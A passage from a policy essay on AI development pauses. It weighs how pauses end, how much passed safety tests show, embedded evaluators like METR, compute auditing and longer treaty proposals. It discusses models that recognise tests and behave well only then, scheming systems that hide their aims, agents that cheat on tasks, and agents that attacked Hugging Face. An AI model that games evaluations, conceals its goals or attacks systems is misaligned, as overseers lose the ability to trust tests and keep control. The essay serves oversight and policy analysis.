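| Minimum wait, with power to extend | Work resumes after the minimum | Someone extends the wait | Work resumes unless someone acts |
| Default of staying stopped | Work resumes once an outsider approves | The stop continues | The stop continues |

Amodei's proposed waiting period has a minimum length that a qualified agency could extend. To extend it, the agency would have to notice a problem, gather evidence and act before the minimum ran out, probably while the company argued against it. If the pause instead continued by default, the company would have to make the case for ending it, and an understaffed agency would delay a model rather than let it through by failing to act in time.

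That default is safer but harder to sustain alone. A company with a three-month lead can't wait indefinitely for approval, so it would need a deadline, perhaps the day its lead shrinks to the amount it wants to keep after the pause. If it restarted then without meeting its safety condition, it could at least say so publicly and list the questions it hadn't answered. Governments and rivals would then know that it had ended the pause because of competition.

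### What a passed test is worth

If a pause ends based on evidence, the decision depends on how good the tests are. Suppose, as Bostrom's testing model does, that a system's chance of failing any one test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe would then have a 51% chance of passing three independent tests in a row (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A company that required three passes would therefore approve this dangerous system about half the time.

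How much the company learns from the passes depends on what else the system might have been. Suppose half of all new systems are like this one and the other half have only a 1% risk, so the average risk is 10.5%. A 1% system passes all three tests 97% of the time. After three passes, the chance that the company has the dangerous kind falls from 50% to 35%, and the average risk falls to 7.6%. A single failure would have raised the chance of the dangerous kind to 95%.

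A failure is much stronger evidence than a pass, so one failure could reasonably extend a pause automatically, while three passes would allow only a small step forward. Fourteen passes would bring the average risk down to 1.9%. To rule out a risk above 1% with 95% confidence, the company would need about 300 passes in a row.

Automated testers can run 300 short tests in a day, but 300 versions of the same scenario may amount to only a few independent tests. The tests might also all share a weakness, such as looking artificial. The next table shows what happens if models of both kinds sometimes recognise a test and always behave well when they do.

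| How often a model recognises a test | Chance that the dangerous system passes three | Average risk after three passes | Tests needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 51% | 7.6% | 14 |
| Half the time | 73% | 9.1% | 29 |
| Nine times in ten | 94% | 10.2% | 149 |
| Always | 100% | 10.5% | No number is enough |

In the last row, the company could test for a year and get results that look excellent, yet learn nothing about the risk. A more capable model will probably recognise more tests, so the same tests may be less informative for each new generation, even though the models pass them more often.

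Testers can improve on these figures by using real tasks, examining the model's internal activity or checking whether their methods catch models they have deliberately made deceptive. But they still have to guess how test failures relate to catastrophes, because there are no past catastrophes to calibrate against. A system with a 20% risk of catastrophe might fail a given test 90% of the time or almost never.

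A pass can justify a step that resembles the test and can be undone, such as letting a model write code under close monitoring, but not a handoff, where the model would face situations that no tester had tried and people might be unable to take back control. Repeated attempts make a pass even weaker evidence. If a company is allowed to rerun the three tests after a failure, the same dangerous system has a 76% chance of passing within two attempts and an 88% chance within three.

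### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's first remedy for companies judging themselves is to let outsiders monitor them. In his September essay, he committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators continuing access. They would verify that it was following its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both its training processes and finished models. He wanted third parties to confirm that companies had taken enough time to make their models safe.

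Six days later the company named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. The evaluators can follow a model through training and speak directly to employees, but there were no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it.

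Anthropic is paying Accenture for the evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture could survive without Anthropic's business, but as both its evaluator and a major customer, it has more than one reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

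On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun work too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its risk assessments, and evaluators in general shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. The update also describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge could spread the practice to Anthropic's competitors, but it doesn't by itself give auditors the power to delay anything.

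The first major result came on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers at least know what kind of thing is missing. But they can't check METR's reasoning, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

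An evaluator with access can still correct a company's account. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. If a pause were set to begin or end at a factor of two, the choice between these wordings could determine whether it did.

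Earlier, in May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. Most of that evidence had appeared since the model's release. The review was careful, but METR found the argument inadequate only after the model was in use, so the review couldn't have delayed the release.

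Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges calls METR understaffed and too close to Anthropic, and points out that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

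Karpf adds that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He compares Anthropic's arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose false accounts Andersen approved. He also expects the pay gap to do damage, because an evaluator doing similar work for a fifth of an Anthropic salary will eventually apply for a job there.

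METR's criticisms in May and its disclosure in November suggest that it doesn't simply approve what it sees. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because an embedded evaluator can't make a company pause for longer. It can make a ceremonial pause embarrassing, which may matter to a company that recruits people on its reputation for safety.

### The power to say no

A government could decide how a pause ends. Amodei wants a law that lets the government block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, with a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, despite "many huge problems" with it, because companies can't be trusted to weigh the public's interest against their own. He expects people to dispute its judgement calls because nobody can yet measure these risks well.

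An official with the power to keep a pause in place may also end it for bad reasons. The Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw two models but has also refused to slow the industry down. A government that wants to win an AI race has some of the same incentives as the company. Requiring officials to publish their reasons would help, and so would letting someone outside the government challenge their decisions, whether to allow work to resume or to block it.

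Approval must not protect a company from liability either. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even when they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees, and calls liability vital but insufficient. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to extend a pause when it doubts that resuming is safe, but that reason weakens once the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth.

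### Criteria written beforehand

The easiest remedy is for a company to publish its criteria before it pauses. The list would include the tests, the results that would extend the pause, the number of attempts allowed and the person who decides. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's admission that in Anthropic's long risk reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A list published in advance would reduce that freedom, because readers would notice if a promised result never appeared.

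A company can still rewrite its own criteria, as Anthropic did. *The Voluntary Brake* says voluntary commitments nevertheless give employees something to cite when their leaders drift from them. Changing a rule in public is also more awkward than never having had one. More basically, nobody knows which results would be enough to end a pause. Criteria written in November might omit a problem that auditors discover in December, so the criteria should let new findings lengthen the pause but never shorten it.

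### Pacing by safety argument

A more ambitious version requires the company to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. An AI company has to convince outside auditors that its model won't cause harm or escape human control. If they aren't convinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns.

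The AI Futures Project opposes relying on safety-case-based pacing now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, imagines a magic box that always shows whether using a model would cause direct harm, and argues that even with this box, blocking only the dangerous uses would be a mistake. Thieves could steal the methods for building a model that the company had decided not to use. The company might also stop too late, even if it knew exactly where the danger began, because slowing down could take longer than it expected. Other countries would have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down today makes a visible sacrifice.

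Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to make confusing, disputed judgements under strong pressure to let work continue, and companies would go on as dangerously as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". Vague standards would allow favouritism. Westover also lists the opposite error, in which auditors hold a company back for so long that an adversary overtakes it.

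Westover would rather slow everyone down immediately with rules that don't depend on judging any particular model. One option is to ban AI research that uses any model made after January 2026. Companies and governments would use the time to improve security, develop a science of risk assessment, and try to negotiate an international ban.

Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. elifland and romeo report that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, would also rather block internal use than move computing power away from research, and that he mostly has a system of risk assessments in mind. One argument for this approach is that a uniform limit slows a careful company as much as a careless one, so neither gains anything by making its models safer. If a good safety case lets a company resume sooner,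 the company has a commercial reason to do the safety work.

Westover's plan also requires judgement, because the international ban would last until people knew how to build powerful AI safely, and somebody would have to decide when they did. Westover accepts this and wants governments to make broad judgements that take risk assessments into account. The dispute is mostly about what should happen while those assessments are still poor.

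Westover has the better argument on that question. A four-month pause won't produce a mature science of risk assessment, so when it ends the auditors will be making the kind of disputed judgement Westover describes. A safety case is useful as an additional requirement before work resumes, because writing one forces a company to state its assumptions. But it is a poor substitute for a minimum wait or a limit on research, because neither of those depends on winning an argument.

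### Telling a real pause from a ceremonial one

Outsiders can check several things without seeing a model's weights.

| What to check | Sign of a real pause | Sign of a ceremonial one |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published before the stop, with results that would extend it | Announced with the decision to resume |
| Judge | An outsider who can refuse, or at least publish a dissent | The company alone |
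| Computing power | Audited records show that the restricted work stopped | Only the company's word |
| Results | Failures and repeated attempts appear in the report | Only the final passes appear |
| Restart | Chips and staff stay on other work until the decision | A launch date and sales plans already depend on resuming |

Records of computing power are the hardest of these to fake, if auditors are thorough. Larsen and Dean would have each company log every job, including the computing power it used and the type of work. They think a company with a strong motive to cheat could get around a basic version, but that tougher auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If 6% of a company's total computing power could go unnoticed, one that normally spends 64% on capability research could secretly continue almost a tenth of that research. That is a serious loophole, but the research would still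 slow substantially. Lifland notes that companies could also use such records to prove that they had kept their word.

Over time, observers can also count how often companies extend their pauses. If each of five pauses had a 30% chance of turning up a good reason to extend it, all five would end on schedule only 17% of the time. A long run of pauses ending on schedule would suggest that nobody was looking very hard for such reasons, or that the findings made no difference.

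Anthropic's delay will be the next case to judge. Before it restarts pretraining in January, the company could publish which improvements it considered essential, which it had achieved, and whether METR agreed. It could also let METR say how much of METR's answer the company had redacted.

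## Whether months are too short, or unnecessary

A pause with good tests and an outside judge could still fail because it was too short. Critics have said this since the first proposal for a six-month pause. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that the moratorium proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter would be better than none, but he didn't sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Other critics think even a few months would be a waste because they see no reason yet to stop.

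### A science that doesn't exist yet

AI researchers took more than 60 years to get from the idea of AI to the systems of 2023. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that making superhuman AI safe, only in the sense that it wouldn't kill everyone, could reasonably take at least half that long.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has since drafted a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might be too short. As evidence that alignment is hard, they note that developers can't stop today's models from cheating on tasks, lying to users or giving in to jailbreaks. That evidence is a little weaker now that AI agents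 have reduced several such failures in small models, though nobody knows whether the same methods would work on a superintelligence.

The usual reply is that AI will do the research much faster. If AI researchers think 100 times as fast as people, four months gives them 33 years of thinking, slightly more than Yudkowsky's 30. Kokotajlo assumes the same speed in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, but gives a longer timeline. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers could solve alignment in a few years. He thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone. The 33-year figure leaves out work that AI can't speed up as much, such as training runs and human checking.

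Scher and colleagues call relying on automated alignment research "an irresponsible gamble". They argue that early human-level systems may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and that building more capable ones would add to the danger. Developers would also need the early systems to be either aligned or controllable enough to do useful work anyway, and Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely. That already looks too pessimistic for today's agents, which have done useful safety research even though some tried to cheat. It may still be right about work that people can't check.

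### Failures that show too late

The interviewer asked Kokotajlo why companies can't just learn from each incident, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. He answered that some failures stay hidden, because a scheming system would conceal its aims until it no longer needed to. Yudkowsky argues that people who get superhuman AI wrong on the first try won't live to learn from the mistake.

Kokotajlo also expects the delays to add up. Developers may change their basic methods several times before they reach superintelligence, and may have to stop and redo training runs each time. Six two-month repeats would take a year. Safety measures can also make each run slower. He thinks all this will probably take more than a year, and he isn't sure a decade would be enough.

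Hidden failures are a problem for a ten-year pause too. If researchers spent ten years repeating today's tests, a model that could fool those tests would still pass. The extra years help only if researchers use them to develop better tests or a different kind of AI. Kokotajlo hopes for the second, with AI researchers helping to design systems that people can understand or even prove safe.

### What nobody can set up in a quarter

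Governments couldn't start checking each other's data centres within a few months either. Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. Scher and colleagues expect world leaders to want at least several years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse of AI and concentration of power, even if somebody solves alignment quickly.

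A short pause also rules out some ways of avoiding a handoff to AI. One is whole brain emulation, in which engineers would copy human minds into computers so that people could think at AI speed. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* gives a very low-confidence guess that a huge effort might achieve this within three to five years of having fairly powerful AI. It describes the chances as "almost hopeless" for a company whose only available time is its lead over competitors.

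A supporter of a buffer can answer that if governments started work on the monitoring technology now, they could have it ready by the time a company reached the threshold. That answers the objection about inspections, but it doesn't help with anything that needs years of work by advanced AI.

### Using up political will

A short pause could also make a longer one harder to get. Karnofsky and Bostrom both feared that a pause would look like a false alarm if nothing bad happened. A government might think it had dealt with the problem, particularly if a company announced that its tests had gone well. Scher and colleagues would therefore prepare for a long halt from the start and let leaders shorten it if alignment proved easier than expected.

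But even people who want long halts expect to begin with something smaller. The MIRI draft includes a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Mowshowitz says policies that seem impossible can become real very quickly in a crisis, as lockdowns and huge cash payments did during Covid.

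Recent events also give little sign that short pauses use up political will. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the summer of 2026, and demands for a slowdown grew afterwards, though the incidents behind the pauses probably contributed more to that growth than the pauses did. A pause in which developers found nothing wrong would be a better test, but there hasn't been one yet.

### What the critics would do instead

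| Proposal | What would stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Large training runs everywhere | Indefinitely |
| PauseAI | Development of large, general models | Until there is broad agreement that people know how to build aligned AI and can do so carefully and democratically |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Potentially decades |
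| Plan A | Intelligence explosions, then all progress beyond top human experts | Until about 2040, or later if alignment remains unsolved |
| Plan B, the fallback | Whatever the United States can stop without losing to China | As long as its lead allows |

Business Insider reported that Yudkowsky's alternative was an indefinite worldwide ban. The campaign group PauseAI also rejects a fixed term. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the group contrasts its proposal with the six-month pause and says that development should resume when people can build provably safe AI. In the meantime, it would allow some approved training runs so that safety researchers could keep learning.

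Under MIRI's more detailed draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10^24 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and monitored those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper limit, so nobody could train another model of that size, though people could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist.

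They also object to saving the pause for the threshold, partly because developers might overshoot it. Another reason is that once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors also have to control how people run it, which is more intrusive than controlling training alone. The second reason seems to me the best argument against waiting. It is much stronger if the company's security is poor, but we have to weigh it against the advantage of having the real system to study.

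A long halt needs far more intrusive rules than a short one. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given capability to a third each year. In a passage that PauseAI quotes, the AI researcher Nora Belrose estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. If both trends continued through a pause, the same capability would cost about half as much after six months (3^0.5 × 2^0.2 = 2.0). After ten years it would cost roughly a millionth as much (3^10 × 2^4 = 945,000), and almost anyone could afford to build the dangerous system. For this reason MIRI would ban research as well as training, and PauseAI wants to stop relevant improvements in chips, but a company pausing for four months needs neither measure.

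Plan A is the AI Futures Project's compromise between a short pause and a ban. Larsen told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Under the deal, the United States and China would track nearly all AI chips, and companies would publish their research methods so that others could check them and catch up. Each country would also be able to destroy the data centres its rival had built since the deal began, so that if the deal collapsed, the race would restart from roughly where it had stopped. To make this possible without starting a war, the United States might, for example, build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

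According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A doesn't aim for 50 years because agreements between rivals tend to break down. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, lasted barely two years. Inspectors would also miss perhaps 1.5% of the chips, which a secret project could use to reach an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than a decade. In the comments on Mowshowitz's post, the scenario's team estimated a chance of about 50% that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040. Some readers would prefer a full shutdown for more than 25 years, which the AI Futures Project calls a serious proposal that might be better than its own.

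The team gives Plan A or something like it only a 5% to 20% chance of happening. If the talks fail, Lifland would fall back on Plan B. Plan B could still last longer than a safety buffer, but competition would limit both in the same way.

### The case against any pause

In June 2026, after Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option of a pause, the AI critic Gary Marcus called its warning a "bait and switch". Futurism quotes him as saying that Anthropic had shown only faster coding, "entirely under human control", and that a faster coding tool probably wouldn't end the world. In September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose customers would be the ones to slow down, objected to a slowdown.

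Marcus's description was out of date a month later, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He still has a point about the larger claim, because AI that speeds up research, even by a factor of two, isn't yet AI that improves itself without people. Someone who thinks that step is decades away has no reason to want a long slowdown now, and Mowshowitz says such people should openly oppose Plan A. This objection is weaker against a pause at the threshold, which would never start if AI never reached that point.

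Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a more moderate case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that its effects will arrive slowly because people and organisations change slowly. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient rather than rely on a slowdown, and think there might be enough time to do so.

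This is a good answer to fears about sudden mass unemployment, since employers have to reorganise their work before AI can replace many people, but it is weaker against the risk of a misaligned model inside an AI company. The company can put a new model to work on its successor within days, and OpenAI's agents didn't need the rest of society to adopt them in order to attack.

Kapoor and colleagues also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If the gap persists, full automation of AI research may take longer, which would make a pause less urgent. But much of the most important safety research is open-ended, so AI would also help less with it during a pause, and a few months would achieve less. The gap therefore weakens the case for a short pause, though not necessarily for a long one.

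Other opponents accept the danger but expect a pause to make it worse. Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules, and would deprive alignment researchers of new systems to test. Bostrom's list of possible harms includes several of these. PauseAI answers that a treaty could cover every country and that governments could find many secret projects by tracking chip sales. It concedes that giving less careful companies time to catch up would be "a fair concern" if the pause had a time limit.

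A safety buffer usually has a time limit, so its supporters need a different answer. The leader can resume before anyone overtakes it, but a real drawback of pausing is that its rivals will be closer by then, and some may be less careful. The objection about research is weaker here, because a company that pauses at the threshold can study its most capable model.

Some people who want a slowdown don't oppose growth. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, and in his scenario the economy eventually doubles about once a year despite the deal. Someone who expects AI to have modest effects will find that forecast absurd, but that dispute is mostly about how powerful AI will become, not about pausing.

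### How much each extra month helps

Nobody has measured how the chance of success rises with the length of a delay, and the published estimates are little help in judging a delay of months. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. Under Plan A, he expects about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. A decade and an international deal would therefore remove most of the danger he sees, but his figures don't show how much of that reduction would come in the first six months. Greenblatt's estimates for Plans A to E don't isolate the effect of time either, because his plans with more time also assume more political will.

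In a wider survey, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk in February 2026 gave a median 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The survey had no question about delay. Memos for the meeting differed on whether automated alignment research was "a genuine strategy or merely a hope", which is close to the question of whether months could be enough. Commenters complained that the attendees came mostly from one part of the field, so the median may not represent AI safety researchers in general.

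### Three levels of difficulty

Defenders of a buffer can answer both groups of critics by saying that it insures against an alignment problem of moderate difficulty. Suppose that when AI reaches the threshold, an easy problem needs no more work, a moderate one needs four more months and a hard one needs eight more years. Suppose also that going ahead before the work is done causes a catastrophe.

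| Difficulty | No delay | Six months | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Safe | Safe, but six months late | Safe, but ten years late |
| Moderate | Catastrophe | **Safe** | Safe |
| Hard | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Safe |

A six-month pause turns a catastrophe into a success only when the problem is moderately hard. If the problem needed 30 years, even the ten-year delay would fail. If the problem is easy, the delay does harm and brings no benefit. At the death rate Bostrom uses, some 31 million people die in six months, and a safe superintelligence might have saved most of them.

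The value of the buffer therefore depends on how likely a moderate problem is. If the problem has a 40% chance of being easy, 20% of being moderate and 40% of being hard, the chance of success is 40% with no delay, 60% with six months and 100% with ten years. If the moderate case is instead put at 5% and the hard case at 55%, six months adds only five percentage points.

We can also use these numbers to work out when it would be a mistake to use up political will on a short pause. Suppose, as an extreme case, that accepting six months destroys any chance of a ten-year deal. With the first set of odds, the short pause gives a 60% chance of success, while holding out for a deal gives 40% plus 60% times the chance of getting one. Holding out is therefore better only if the chance of a deal is above 33%. With the second set, it is better if that chance is above about 8%, which is within Plan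 A's estimate of 5% to 20%. If half of all deals would collapse before they did any good, the break-even points double to 67% and 17%.

Someone who thinks alignment is fairly likely to be moderately difficult should therefore take the six months even if this does some harm to the prospects of a future treaty, but that harm should worry someone much more if they are almost certain that alignment is either easy or very hard. In practice, the choice is rarely this strict, since a company can pause while governments negotiate.

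A pause might also reveal that the problem is hard, if every round of retraining fails. But if the model has learned to hide its aims, the company can't tell a hard problem from a moderate one it has solved, and it goes ahead after six months believing the pause worked.
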